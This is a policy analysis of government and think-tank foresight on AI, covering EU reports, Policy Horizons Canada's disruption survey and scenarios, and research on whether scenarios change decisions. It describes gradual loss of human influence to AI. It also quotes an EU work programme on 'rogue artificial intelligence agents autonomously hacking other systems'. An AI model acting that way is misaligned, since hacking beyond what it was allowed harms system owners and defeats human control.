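### An unofficial set of AI scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that the Commission cited on jobs, has written scenarios of the kind the EU institutions lack. *The future of AI* gives policymakers five scenarios running to 2029, with two endings each, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. The main scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop it.

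The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Staff began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 possible combinations. They used morphological analysis, as the UK government had, and removed pairs and triplets of outcomes that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. They then grouped the remaining combinations into types and revised the draft scenarios with outside experts.

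The team removed some scenarios more because of the set's purpose than because they were implausible. For example, it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, explaining that these were less relevant to policy, not unlikely. A reader who doesn't know this could conclude that open models almost always lead to disaster.

The nine factors are about what AI can do, whether it is safe, and how countries and companies compete, and none is about society. The team had considered job loss, defined as AI raising US unemployment by at least five percentage points, but dropped it because it depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. It also dropped rapid adoption because it saw this as a consequence of other factors, and public backlash because it saw this as a cause of them.

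These choices followed the rule that each core factor should be as independent of the others as possible. This is reasonable, since a factor that always moves with another adds nothing. But slow social changes nearly always have earlier causes, so the rule tends to exclude them. The rule also assumes that a cause determines its outcome. The two UK scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are a good argument against that, because they have the same AI but very different job losses. European unemployment also might not follow the American figure, because employment laws differ.

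The narratives do address society, and human agency is one of their themes. In the Big AI scenario, a few companies provide agents that plan, write and chat, and people gradually come to rely on them in daily life. Scepticism fades because the agents are useful, though some people see a loss of agency where others see progress. In one ending, digital workers drive growth but leave human workers behind. In the other, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. People can lose influence this way without any machine disobeying them, although somebody clearly gains it.

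In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits, and companies turn to smaller, cheaper models that run on phones and laptops. In one ending, A Bright Winter, modest AI is part of nearly every area of life by 2029. Neither set of UK scenarios includes such a future. The Centre for Future Generations presents it as a happy one, in which the slower pace gives most people time to adapt and doctors learn to check the AI's advice. They might, but hospital staff could also gradually forget how they worked before AI. The other ending is mostly about cyberattacks, so neither ending explores what people might lose even while everything goes well.

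The Plateau scenario is already wrong about technology, because it has AI progress levelling off in late 2026, around the time that AI systems produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The Centre's broader conclusion, that no scenario leaves society as it was because even wide use of existing AI could change work and cultural institutions, has held up better.

### From foresight to law

The European Commission's 2020 *Questions and Answers* about its first foresight report stated that later reports would inform the yearly State of the Union address and the work programme, the Commission's annual list of planned initiatives. The Joint Research Centre also uses the word "inform", but doesn't name any initiative that the Commission added to the list or dropped from it because of a report.

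The latest programme shows how hard it is to find an effect of the foresight reports. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), adopted on 4 November 2026, includes a European corporation for critical raw materials and further steps towards a Savings and Investments Union, which should help companies raise capital. The 2025 foresight report had recommended action on both. But the Commission based that report partly on strategies it already had, so the same ideas would probably be in the programme without the report. Neither the introduction nor the chapter on competitiveness cites foresight.

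The programme's treatment of AI is also narrower than the report's. Its introduction mentions "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the year's troubles. The chapter on competitiveness promises a plan for AI in five areas of industry, more support for chips and computing, and measures to protect human creativity. The creativity measures do concern a slow change, but the plans for industry are about using more AI and don't address what widespread use would do to wage taxes or to people's ability to challenge decisions.

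Foresight also enters lawmaking through Better Regulation, the European Commission's rules for preparing laws. Officials normally write an impact assessment for a major proposal, comparing the likely effects of several options. The Commission recommends using foresight to define the problem, assess impacts, stress-test options and evaluate existing laws, and its Better Regulation Toolbox contains practical guidance.

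The Commission seems to describe this as help for officials rather than a test that every proposal must pass. Even a strict requirement would be weak evidence that foresight changes laws, because an official could meet it by adding a page on megatrends to a finished impact assessment. Stronger evidence would be an assessment in which the preferred option failed in one future scenario and the Commission chose a different option. The Commission's account of how foresight supports policy gives no such example and names no impact assessment or AI law that relied on a scenario.

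The AI measures in the 2025 report predate it. The Commission cites its planned AI gigafactories, which are large computing centres, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI as promising examples. Here the Commission is endorsing existing policy, and it would be harder to show that the foresight report influenced policy. The work programme also announces a "revamped" Better Regulation framework, but it is unclear from that passage whether the foresight guidance remains part of it.

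In April 2024, Maroš Šefčovič, then an Executive Vice-President of the Commission, thanked the ESPAS team and said he had just shared their report with the other commissioners. He believed it would be valuable for the next term (Šefčovič, 2024, *EVP Šefčovič speech on the ESPAS Global Trends Report*). The report did influence another foresight report, the Commission's in 2025, which used it as a source, including for the projected loss of 17 million people of working age.

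The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which represents employers, workers and other groups, adopted a formal opinion on the 2025 report. The opinion appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 2 July 2026, almost ten months after the report. The committee is a member of ESPAS, which the Commission consulted while writing the report. The opinion shows that an institution read the report and responded to it, but not whether anyone changed a policy as a result.

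### Answers to the five questions

1. Does slow change distinguish one scenario from another? Neither official report has scenarios. Slow changes are the main content of both, but each leads into a single future. In the Centre for Future Generations' set, technology and competition separate the main scenarios, though the loss of agency is central to Big AI.

2. Does the report explain cause and effect? The Commission explains well how ageing affects taxes and how algorithms divide voters. For AI and jobs it gives a warning and a footnote. In their summary, Noonan and colleagues explain how inequality can weaken democracy but treat technology's effects more vaguely.

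3. Do changes in one domain drive changes in another? Yes, and ESPAS made such links a main theme. The best examples involve ageing, inequality and social media. AI stays outside the chain that runs from work through taxes to the welfare state, although the Commission describes nearly every part of that chain.

4. Can people lose influence without an attack, an accident or a disobedient AI? They can in the Commission's account of democracy, through personalised feeds and the political power of technology companies. Otherwise the Commission worries about the Union losing influence to foreign suppliers. Big AI goes further, since people there accept their dependence because it makes life easier.

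5. Does the report name signs to watch? The Commission has no list of signs for AI, but it is better placed than most to make one. It regularly surveys trust in the EU and national governments, and it considers its dashboard of wellbeing indicators ready for use in evaluating policies. It also publishes a yearly report on taxation, which would be an obvious place to track how much revenue still comes from wages and how much of any fall is due to AI instead of ageing.

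## Canada's reports on disruptions, AI and social mobility

The EU's foresight reports explain ageing, inequality and distrust fairly well but mostly leave AI out of the explanation. Canada's federal foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, put AI in the same survey as housing, health care and democracy, and asked which of these disruptions would make the others more likely. It then wrote twenty short "insights" about AI, four AI scenarios, and a scenario in which hardly any Canadians can move up in life.

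The unit helps the rest of the federal government think ahead. A steering committee of deputy ministers, the most senior civil servants in Canadian departments, guides its work. Its reports don't necessarily represent the government's views, and they don't recommend policies or predict the future. Many readers missed this in April 2025, when a party leader quoted one of the reports during an election campaign.

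### How 500 people rated 35 disruptions

Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) covers 35 events and conditions that Canada might have to prepare for, from world war to an economic boom in the North. It describes each one in the present tense, as if it had already happened. Staff drew them from published research, expert interviews, conversations with policymakers and workshops with foresight practitioners.

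Around 500 people from inside and outside the federal government, including foresight experts, then rated the disruptions in a survey. They scored each one from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and estimated how many years away it was, from one to ten or more. The unit ranked the disruptions by likelihood and impact combined. Asking about the two separately was an improvement on the OECD's survey, which covered both with a single score for importance.

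Five of the top ten have a lot to do with gradual change:

| Disruption | Overall rank | Rank for likelihood | Rank for impact | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Billionaires run the world | 5 | 5 | Below 10 | 5 |
| Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | 10 | Below 10 | 6 |
| Downward social mobility is the norm | 8 | 6 | Below 10 | 5 |
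| Democratic systems break down | 10 | Below 10 | 9 | 6 |

AI ranked sixth overall but was not in the top ten for impact. This is possible because respondents thought many of the highest-impact disruptions were unlikely. World war, for example, ranked first for impact but missed the overall top ten. Respondents thought falling social mobility was more likely than AI running wild, but AI ranked higher overall, so they must have expected AI to have the larger impact.

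"Artificial intelligence runs wild" describes a gradual change in which AI develops rapidly and spreads everywhere, society can't keep up, and people don't widely understand where and how organisations use it. The title suggests a machine out of control, but nothing has to malfunction for this to happen.

It is also hard to tell whether AI has started running wild, because the description sets no threshold. One respondent could have thought that it already had while another was waiting for a disaster, and nobody could show later which of them was right.

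The timings have a similar weakness because they are averages, which can hide disagreement, as with the OECD's scores. On average, respondents placed all 35 disruptions more than two but less than ten years away. The six-year average for AI could combine answers from people who expected it almost at once and people who expected it much later, but the unit didn't publish the spread of answers.

A bigger omission is the loss of jobs to AI, which is not one of the 35 disruptions. The paragraph on AI running wild covers privacy, bias, disinformation, energy use and threats to infrastructure, but not employment. The entry on social mobility mentions insecure work without explaining why it is insecure.

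### How one disruption could set off another

Policy Horizons Canada chose seven disruptions and asked respondents to pick two others that each one would make more likely. It used the answers to map nine linked disruptions. Six are in the overall top ten: AI running wild, the loss of shared truth, billionaires running the world, democratic breakdown, cyberattacks on infrastructure and overwhelmed emergency services. The other three, unmet basic needs, clashes over values and the unravelling of national unity, ranked lower but have strong links to those six.

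The descriptions of the disruptions give the steps of one causal chain. AI develops faster than governments can regulate it, because competing companies and countries have reasons to cut corners. Undetectable AI-generated content floods the places where people get their information, and more people live in separate realities. Public bodies struggle to communicate basic messages about health or education. Once groups no longer agree on what is happening, governments may be unable to build a national consensus, and democratic institutions become harder to preserve.

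The unit says that linked disruptions could form feedback loops but doesn't trace one. For example, a province might want to stop landlords from screening tenants with AI. If half the voters believe the evidence of discrimination is fake, the ban will probably fail, and the software will spread further.

The same outcome can also come about when very rich people who control strategic technologies use their companies, foundations and investments to shape public policy. This resembles the version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson finds convincing.

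The unit warns that the links don't imply cause and effect, but it reasons as if they did when it argues that the six top disruptions are even more probable because they are so closely linked. That follows only if respondents ignored the links when they scored likelihood. If two disruptions each have a 50% chance, both happen 25% of the time if they are independent and 50% of the time if they always occur together. The link doubles the chance that both happen, but each disruption still has a 50% chance. The map is therefore a good reason to plan for combinations of disruptions, but it doesn't justify raising the odds of any single one.

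Falling social mobility isn't on the map, so the map has no path from AI through people's livelihoods to their faith in democracy.

### Trust, delegation and systems that are hard to remove

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025) contains the first ten of the unit's insights about AI. Staff reviewed the literature, talked to policy analysts and decision makers in government, and held long conversations with AI experts. They don't say how many experts they consulted or how they chose the ten subjects. Each insight describes the present, then possible futures, and ends with a list of implications.

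The unit's evidence on trust doesn't fit well under its heading, "Lack of trust in AI could impede its adoption". One index of Canadians' trust in AI fell by 6% between 2018 and 2024, yet a 2024 poll found that 30% of Canadians used AI, up from 25% a year earlier. Perhaps people use it mainly for things that require little trust. But the unit also observes that adoption can feel forced, and in that case distrust won't slow it much and people will depend on something they dislike.

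On governance, the unit focuses on institutions that use AI to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to predict childcare benefits fraud, and it wrongly identified tens of thousands of families as owing large debts. Over 3,000 children had to leave their homes, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021. Policy Horizons Canada expects some institutions to keep such systems running for far longer than they should, because they have already spent so much or because a rollout is hard to undo. The people affected may have to prove that the prediction was wrong.

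An official can act on this explanation, for instance by refusing to buy any system that has no plan for its removal. The Dutch case also includes the kind of corrective reaction that Jedlička says the gradual disempowerment argument leaves out, though it came too late for many of the families.

Policy Horizons Canada's later insight, *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025), discusses delegation. A parent could give an agent a standing instruction to return the daycare's attendance form, and an advanced agent might run a whole business while the owner enjoys the profits. The unit expects agents to displace people in support and go-between roles, such as salespeople, brokers, caseworkers and assistants. As agents make more decisions, it becomes harder to find where an error happened and who is responsible.

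Better technology may not solve this. In an insight on reliability, Policy Horizons Canada (2025) notes that the remaining false statements may become harder to detect. A caseworker who finds a mistake in one file out of ten will keep checking, but will probably stop if the rate falls to one in a thousand.

Policy Horizons Canada suggests that AI agents could improve government consultations by automating people's participation. This claim deserves more suspicion. Automation might help someone with two jobs take part, but if the ministry also uses AI to summarise the responses, a whole consultation could take place without anyone thinking about the question.

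The account of the technology itself is thin. In February 2025 the unit still wrote that people considered GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the most powerful model. It mostly treats AI as a single technology that spreads and doesn't distinguish levels of capability as the OECD's scenarios do, so readers can't tell which implications depend on better AI and which only require wider use of existing AI.

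### Four scenarios that could all happen at once

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) combines twenty insights into four scenarios, illustrated with comic strips, stories and invented documents, some dated 2035.

In AI Everywhere All at Once, sensors and personal agents fill schools, homes and stations, and many people have accepted the end of privacy. In Wired for Connection, people let agents manage their friendships and make decisions for them. A woman in a pub approaches a man without having their agents introduce them first. He slips away, and his agent sends her a polite rejection that questions her unwillingness to use an agent for self-improvement. No law requires anyone to have an agent, but people find those without one inefficient to deal with, so each person who starts using one makes it a little harder for the rest to refuse.

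Algorithms in the Shadows describes a future missing from both sets of UK scenarios, in which unimpressive AI is used everywhere. Institutions have rushed to deploy cheap systems they know are biased and unreliable, and hardly anyone can establish who is responsible for a decision. In one comic strip, a woman with a good job and good credit applies for 22 apartments and is instantly rejected each time. Her landlord's software marked her down because her brother comes over at night to look after her son, and it flagged some toys outside as a sign of an undeclared tenant. The software shares its conclusions with other landlords. The rejection screen includes an "Override" button, but a landlord with plenty of other applicants has no reason to press it.

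None of the other governments' reports describes someone losing influence to AI as clearly. A person keeps formal control throughout, and the software is neither hostile nor especially intelligent.

In Automation's Ripples and Riptides, AI changes most jobs without fully replacing them. Firms adopt it, abandon it and adopt it again, and some try to rehire the people they laid off. Employees spend long hours correcting its mistakes, which bores and exhausts them. Policy Horizons Canada lists human review as a limit on productivity, because an AI system whose output a person has to review is only as fast as its reviewer. This limit also gives managers a motive to cut back on reviews, and might explain why people in the UK's Transformation Economy overrule their AI agents less and less.

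The four scenarios are poorly suited to stress-testing policy because they could all come true together, so a department that tests a policy against all four has tested it against roughly one future. AI is widespread in each, and they differ mainly in which part of life they describe. Only Algorithms in the Shadows depends on a clear assumption about the technology, which is that it stays unreliable. None describes a Canada where AI progress stalls or where AI outperforms experts at nearly everything.

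### A Canada where hardly anyone moves up

Policy Horizons Canada's *Future Lives* (2025), subtitled "Social mobility in question", describes what Canada might look like in 2040 if one disruption from the 2024 survey came about. In this scenario, most people are stuck in the class they were born into, and many fear sliding further down.

In the scenario, post-secondary education is no longer a reliable way to move up in society, and many people can't realistically hope to own a home. Canadians see inheritance as the only dependable way to get ahead. They rarely meet anyone from another class, partly because dating apps filter by class. Young people still want success but don't expect it.

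AI is the sixth change, and the report covers it in one short paragraph. In the scenario, AI has reduced the value of human labour, so there is less creative and knowledge work, and most people get by on gig work and side jobs. AI assistants make it easier to organise work and earn money, but the best ones are expensive, which favours people who already have money. Without AI, the scenario would still include unaffordable homes and inherited status, but it would lose the main reason why hard work no longer pays.

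The unit then lists 24 possible consequences, and its habit of linking different parts of life works well here. People who see no way to improve their status could spend less, which would shrink the consumer economy. A small number of very wealthy older people could decide which new businesses get money. Young workers could emigrate, leaving fewer people to support the old. Some people could trade goods and services directly with each other, which would reduce tax revenue. Others could blame the state and stop recognising its legitimacy.

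The longer horizon also makes it easier to show gradual change. Looking ahead to 2040 allows time for a generation to grow up expecting nothing from work, whereas in the UK's Transformation Economy scenario, mass job losses and their consequences have to fit into two years.

Policy Horizons Canada expects frustrated workers to join unions and disrupt the economy with strikes, but strikes are a weaker threat when labour has lost much of its value. They might still be effective in care, farming and construction, where the unit expects labour shortages because AI can't easily replace people.

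It also suggests that governments may come to seem irrelevant if people meet their basic needs without them. Kulveit and colleagues fear the reverse, that people will become irrelevant to governments. If both happened, governments would have little reason to win back citizens they no longer needed.

### How readers turned the scenario into a prediction

The brief appeared in January 2025 and attracted little attention until the federal election campaign that spring. *Everything you need to know about the 'downward social mobility' report* (Dawson, 2025) reports that the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, mentioned the brief on 22 April while presenting his party's platform. He said it painted "a terrifying picture of a spiral of economic depression and cost inflation".

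Headlines and columns went further. blogTO's *Federal report offers dystopian outlook on what Canada will become by 2040* (2025) calls the future a scenario in its text but not in its headline. The Deep Dive's *Canada 2040* describes "9 in 10" Canadians as trapped in the class they were born into, a figure the unit never gave. An opinion column, Troy Media's *Ottawa foresees a future of despair for Canadians. And shrugs*, calls the brief a "dire forecast" and opens with Canadians foraging for food. The brief lists hunting, fishing and foraging on public land as one of its 24 consequences, and the unit wrote only that people "may" do it.

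The same confusion had appeared earlier in Canadian HR Reporter's *Maturing tech shifting workplaces, economy*, which said the unit's 2019 report on the future of work "predicts" what workers may face.

These readers were mistaken, but the unit made the mistake easy to make. Policy Horizons Canada said that the future it described was plausible but not one it desired, and that upward mobility might never become so rare. However, it published only one scenario and wrote it in the present tense. Eight months earlier, it had also reported that survey respondents considered falling social mobility the sixth most likely of 35 disruptions and about five years away. Anyone who had read both reports could reasonably have concluded that the unit expected a future like the one in the scenario. A second scenario in which mobility recovered would have made it much harder to write a headline about what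 Canada "will become".

Troy Media also complained that Ottawa offered no solutions, but the unit's job is to describe possible problems, not to make policy. The criticism would be fair if aimed at the departments responsible for housing and jobs.

### Who has used the reports

Within days of the 2024 survey's release, *Disruptions on the Horizons Report Gives Us a Guide* (2024), a column from Canada's NDP on the website of its MP Carol Hughes, presented it to voters as a guide to the country's coming challenges. Canadian Government Executive's *Policy Horizons* (2025) introduced the unit and its 35 disruptions to public-sector managers. Amell's *AI Safety, Cybersecurity, and Open Scholarship* discussed the AI report for a university policy observatory. These pieces show that the reports were read, but none documents a changed decision.

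Any influence the reports had on AI policy might be visible in Canada's 2026 national AI strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* credits a 2025 consultation in which more than 11,000 Canadians and 28 task force members took part. The strategy aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034, and to add nearly $200 billion to the economy through better productivity.

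In its 2026 scenarios, Policy Horizons Canada warns that AI may not fix Canada's productivity problem, because savings in one place could create costs in another, and that businesses may feel pressure to adopt AI too early. It would therefore make sense to test the targets in Canada's AI strategy against Automation's Ripples and Riptides. *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy*, by the Canadian think tank Public Policy Forum, finds the strategy "quietest" on job losses, although a fivefold rise in adoption would be bound to affect the labour market. The Forum wants the country to prepare for a range of scenarios. Policy Horizons' scenario about work would be a start, but it doesn't estimate how many jobs might be lost.

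### Answers to the five questions

1. Does slow change distinguish one scenario from another? Slow changes fill all four AI scenarios, which is partly why the four are so alike. *Future Lives* is entirely about slow change but has no second scenario to contrast with the first.

2. Does the report explain cause and effect? The unit explains well why institutions keep faulty systems and why responsibility gets lost between people and software. The survey links are weaker, because respondents chose which disruptions go together without having to say why.

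3. Do changes in one domain drive changes in another? The unit tried harder than any of the others to show that they do, and both the map and the list of consequences in *Future Lives* are useful for this. However, neither has a link from AI through wages to tax revenue. The unit describes cheaper labour and a poorer state in the same brief but blames the state's lost revenue on informal trade, tax evasion and emigration.

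4. Can people lose influence without an attack, an accident or a disobedient AI? Yes, and ordinary people do so in everyday situations. The rejected tenant and the woman in the pub both lose out to systems that work more or less as their users want.

5. Does the report name signs to watch? No, although repeating the survey would at least have shown whether opinions were shifting. The federal catalogue lists *Disruptions on the horizon* as an annual series, but the only issue is from 2024. One of the invented documents suggests a better sign. In a letter dated January 2035, a car insurer offers a customer $8,634.74 because it used a discriminatory AI system between 2025 and 2033. A regulator could measure every year how long people wait for someone to correct a wrong automated decision.

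## What evidence there is that foresight changes government decisions

A Canadian party leader quoted a federal foresight report during an election campaign, the UK's health department adapted the government's AI scenarios, and an international assessment of AI safety drew on the OECD's scenarios. None of this shows that a government decided anything differently. Researchers and parliamentary committees that have studied foresight in general have some evidence that scenarios change what experts recommend, but much less evidence about what governments do afterwards.

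### Use, citation and changed decisions

Uptake, meaning any documented use of a foresight report in government, has three levels. Officials may use a report, for instance in a workshop. A policy document may cite it. Or the report may change a decision.

The use of foresight is easy to document because organisers keep lists of participants. Citations of foresight reports are also easy to find, but they are weak evidence of influence, because an official can choose a policy first and look for supporting reports later. To show that a report changed a decision, a researcher has to know what the government would have decided without it.

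Linking foresight work to a government decision is difficult partly because of the delay. A workshop in 2026 might influence a software contract in 2031, after most of the participants have moved to other jobs. The contract will also depend on the budget, the minister, the suppliers and the lawyers. The School of International Futures (SOIF), which helps governments and companies use foresight, ran into this problem when it compared eight countries for the Government Office for Science. Its report, *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), found that policymakers valued foresight, but that it was much harder to link a particular piece of work to a particular change in policy.

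Like the warnings in Global Trends, a scenario can prompt the action that keeps it from coming true. Suppose officials read about the collapse in junior recruitment in the UK's Transformation Economy scenario and start paying firms to train beginners. If recruitment holds up, the employment figures would look the same whether the payments prevented the collapse or the firms had never planned to stop hiring.

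One way round these problems is to measure people's judgements instead of waiting for outcomes. Researchers can ask people what they would do, show them some scenarios, and ask again.

### Experts who judged investments twice

*Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three field experiments at US transport agencies. The agencies asked transport executives, company owners, government planners and academics which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years, and told them that their advice would inform real plans. Phadnis and colleagues had found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement, all with students. In one, business students became less confident in their forecasts, and in another, psychology students became more confident.

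Each expert first answered an online questionnaire about whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, while giving every group a similar mix of backgrounds. On the morning of a one-day workshop, each group discussed its own scenario. Members divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. In the afternoon, everyone learned about the other scenarios and heard how the other groups had voted. The experts answered the original questions again after each stage.

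At an ocean port considering 15 investments, experts changed 288 of 404 answers after the morning session, either in the recommendation or in their confidence in it. The changes tended to follow the scenario. Of the changed answers about investments that the expert's group had found useful, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed answers. Of those about investments the group had found wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% of all changed answers.

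The scenarios didn't make the experts less confident, although advocates often recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence. Average confidence at the port was 81% both before and at the end of the workshop. Experts who had been certain of an answer changed it only 37% of the time, about half as often as the whole group. This could be a problem for scenarios about AI and work, because an official who is certain that new jobs always replace old ones probably most needs to consider the alternative.

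Before and after a workshop, 27 experts at a federal transport agency chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for that type of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share favouring one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

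This is the most important result for gradual change, where much of the danger lies in steps that are hard to undo. A welfare department that shifted in the same direction might lease its assessment software for three years and keep some caseworkers, instead of signing a fifteen-year contract and laying them all off.

The experiments had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. Some answers would have changed anyway, since people often answer the same question differently a few days later. Random inconsistency wouldn't explain why the answers moved in the direction of the scenario, but the experts had also spent the morning listening to colleagues, who may have persuaded them. Each expert's own vote also helped decide whether an investment counted as useful, so some of the match was built in.

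The result on flexibility depends on few people. The least flexible option was chosen 53 fewer times, and if four experts had changed their minds about all 13 types of infrastructure, that would account for 52 of them.

The experts were not accountable for their recommendations and used the scenarios only once. Phadnis and colleagues didn't test how long the effect lasted or whether the agencies built anything different, so the experiments don't show whether the changed advice affected the agencies' decisions.

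A government could run a better test at little cost. A department deciding whether to automate twenty similar services could choose ten by lottery and hold a scenario workshop for the teams that run them. It could give the other ten teams an ordinary planning session of the same length, then compare the contracts the two groups sign. Departments that already stress-test policies would need to add little more than the lottery and a record of the results.

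### Reports that officials use and reports they shelve

There are no experiments on whether foresight changes government decisions, so most of the evidence comes from interviews. SOIF compared government foresight in Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and held a workshop with more than thirty experienced practitioners.

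Foresight units had more influence when they were close to the head of government. But other departments often found these central units out of touch with their daily pressures, so the units needed a go-between. The go-between was a powerful individual in Singapore and Malaysia, and another unit in Canada. Officials were also more committed to foresight they had helped produce. One interviewee called reports a very limited part of the work.

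Starting early also helped. Policy Horizons Canada began studying social trends well before anyone asked, when departments were interested mainly in the economy and national security. When departments began to worry about social trends, the unit already had a framework to offer. Demand for work on slow change will often come late, and a unit that only answers requests will have nothing ready.

These findings are plausible but hard to test. SOIF provides foresight services itself, as do many of the people it interviewed. It also didn't compare successful units with similar ones that had failed. Closeness to leaders may make foresight effective, or leaders who already want foresight may keep its practitioners close.

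The governments' own measures of success are weak too. Policy Horizons Canada judges its influence by feedback from senior officials, the number of requests it gets and its continued existence. Requests show that somebody finds the work useful, though it may not affect their decisions. Continued existence is even weaker evidence. The US Global Trends series ran for 28 years and then ended, and neither fact shows whether it changed any decisions.

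Four years before Global Trends was cancelled, Scoblic (2021) concluded in *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* that it had little direct impact on policy. He found that American agencies produce many strategies but rarely base them on foresight, and that their foresight programmes had an "episodic" effect on policy. *Strategic Foresight in the Federal Government*, based on interviews with people involved with foresight in 19 agencies, similarly found that foresight was increasing but "not fully institutionalized" (quoted in First Branch Forecast's *Foresight in the Federal Government*, 2020).

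The exception was the US Coast Guard, which had been running scenario exercises for 23 years. Scoblic found that repeating them had led its leaders to think about the future more often and had influenced what they did in the short term. Even sceptics in the service saw some value in the exercises, which cost little.

The Coast Guard also provides one of the few specific claims of a changed decision. According to Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019), the Coast Guard put more emphasis on Arctic missions in 2005 after its foresight work. This is a good example because it includes a specific action and date, but the ice was already melting, and the Coast Guard might have made the same change without the foresight work. The claim would be much stronger if a record from before the exercise showed that planners had ranked the Arctic low.

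More recently, the Coast Guard has turned its scenarios into games. RAND's *Paratus Futurum* describes how, in the second year, players had to carry out the service's actual strategy without knowing which future they were in until partway through. This is a harder test than an ordinary workshop, where participants know the scenario before they judge the plan. It also resembles gradual change more closely, because people living through such change don't know which scenario they are in. RAND reports that the games helped participants stop thinking in short planning cycles, and that the results helped a new Commandant develop her strategy.

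Repeating a foresight exercise probably matters more for slow change than for emergencies. A team that meets every few years can check whether managers overrule their AI systems less often than they did at the time of the last meeting, rather than only imagine a future in which managers no longer do so.

### Why slow change suffers most

In the UK, the most thorough official criticism of short-term thinking came from the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of MPs who chair other House of Commons committees. After a year-long inquiry, it called for an end to "siloed, short-term thinking" (*Urgent reform of Whitehall culture required to improve strategic decision making*, 2024) and wanted the government to connect foresight clearly with its decisions. The committee's chair, Bernard Jenkin, had been asking for something similar since 2010. He recalled in Civil Service World's *Can government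 change its culture of short-termism?* that the government had dismissed the report of his first inquiry.

Short political terms are the most familiar obstacle. They discourage all preparation, especially for gradual change. A flood or a cyberattack could happen before the next election, so even a selfish minister has some reason to prepare for one. If a benefits office gradually loses the staff who can correct its software, a later minister will probably face the consequences. MPs respond to similar incentives. Local Government Lawyer's *MPs set out recommendations on improving select committee scrutiny* reports the Liaison Committee's concern that the election cycle draws committees towards events such as company collapses and away from longer-term questions.

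Emergencies also take staff and attention away from slow problems. In the late 1990s the US Air Force had a strong long-range planning process, according to interviews published in *Foresight in the Federal Government*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Air Force concentrated on current operations and worried less about what might happen in 20 or 30 years.

Longer terms of office wouldn't solve the whole problem. Scoblic argues that officials also focus on the near future because it is easier to predict, so telling them to think further ahead won't help. They need a way to handle the uncertainty, which scenarios can provide. This seems right for AI, since even a minister with twenty years in office would find next year's staffing budget easier to think about than the balance of power between citizens and machines.

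Slow problems often have no clear owner. Simon Case, then the UK's most senior civil servant, gave an example in evidence to the Liaison Committee (*Scrutiny of Strategic Thinking in Government*, 2024). He considered Contest, the counter-terrorism strategy, one of the government's best, but he said it began with several years of confusion over what the Home Office and the Cabinet Office should each do, until the Home Office took charge.

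That happened with a danger everybody recognised. If AI reduces wages, and tax revenue then falls and public services deteriorate, the welfare department, the Treasury and the health service will each face a problem that began outside its own area.

The link between foresight and budgets is also weak. SOIF found that treasuries look far ahead, 40 years in New Zealand's case, but mostly to project costs, and that they usually assess spending one project at a time. It found no treasury that used its powers to make the government consider the long term before deciding where to invest. SOIF does describe a unit in Singapore's finance ministry whose job is to build foresight into budgets, but doesn't explain why this isn't an exception. *Senior MPs urge civil service to 'break cycle of siloed, short-term thinking'* (Markson, 2024) reports that the Liaison Committee made similar criticisms of the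 UK Treasury but thought a major reorganisation would be too disruptive.

Judging projects separately is particularly risky when small steps add up. Suppose ten benefits offices each ask the Treasury for money to automate their work, and each says that caseworkers from the other nine can help if its software fails. Each application is reasonable on its own. But once the Treasury has approved all ten, no caseworkers are left to help, a problem that appeared in none of the applications.

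The problem is worse because policymakers, according to SOIF's interviewees, prefer numbers and distrust the stories and early signs that foresight often relies on. Accidents quickly produce figures, such as deaths, losses and hours without power, but a gradual loss of influence doesn't. A sceptical official can use the lack of figures as a reason not to collect any.

Governments can neglect sudden dangers too. SOIF notes that many foresight exercises had covered pandemics before Covid-19, and that governments still failed to act on the warnings.

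### Committees, commissioners and legal duties

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, and other countries often cite it as a model. Its 17 members consider long-term trends, especially in science and technology. In each parliamentary term, the prime minister's office publishes a report on the future, and the committee responds. A year before each election, the 12 ministries review the future of their own fields so that the incoming government has recent reviews to work with.

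This arrangement ensures regular discussion of slow change, which would otherwise have no set time. But SOIF describes the committee's work without measuring its effect on laws or spending. At a Liaison Committee hearing, the MP Angus Brendan MacNeil praised Finland's work and asked what the Finns criticised about it. The witness answered a different part of his question, and nobody returned to the subject.

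The Liaison Committee recommended a similar committee for the UK, to examine strategy across departments and represent the interests of future generations. In its reply, published in the Liaison Committee's *Promoting national strategy* (2025), the government accepted most of the recommendations but not this one, saying that existing committees already examine departments' strategies. That is a weak reason, since the proposal was meant for problems that no single department is responsible for.

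Others raised better objections. Sophie Howe, a former Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, supported the idea but warned the inquiry that other committees might leave the long term to the new one. A health committee, for instance, should still ask the health secretary about future trends. In a Commons debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023), an MP had the opposite worry, that an earlier plan to widen the Liaison Committee's own role would let it take over everyone else's responsibilities. Both could happen, since committees can resent a rival and still willingly leave it the difficult questions.

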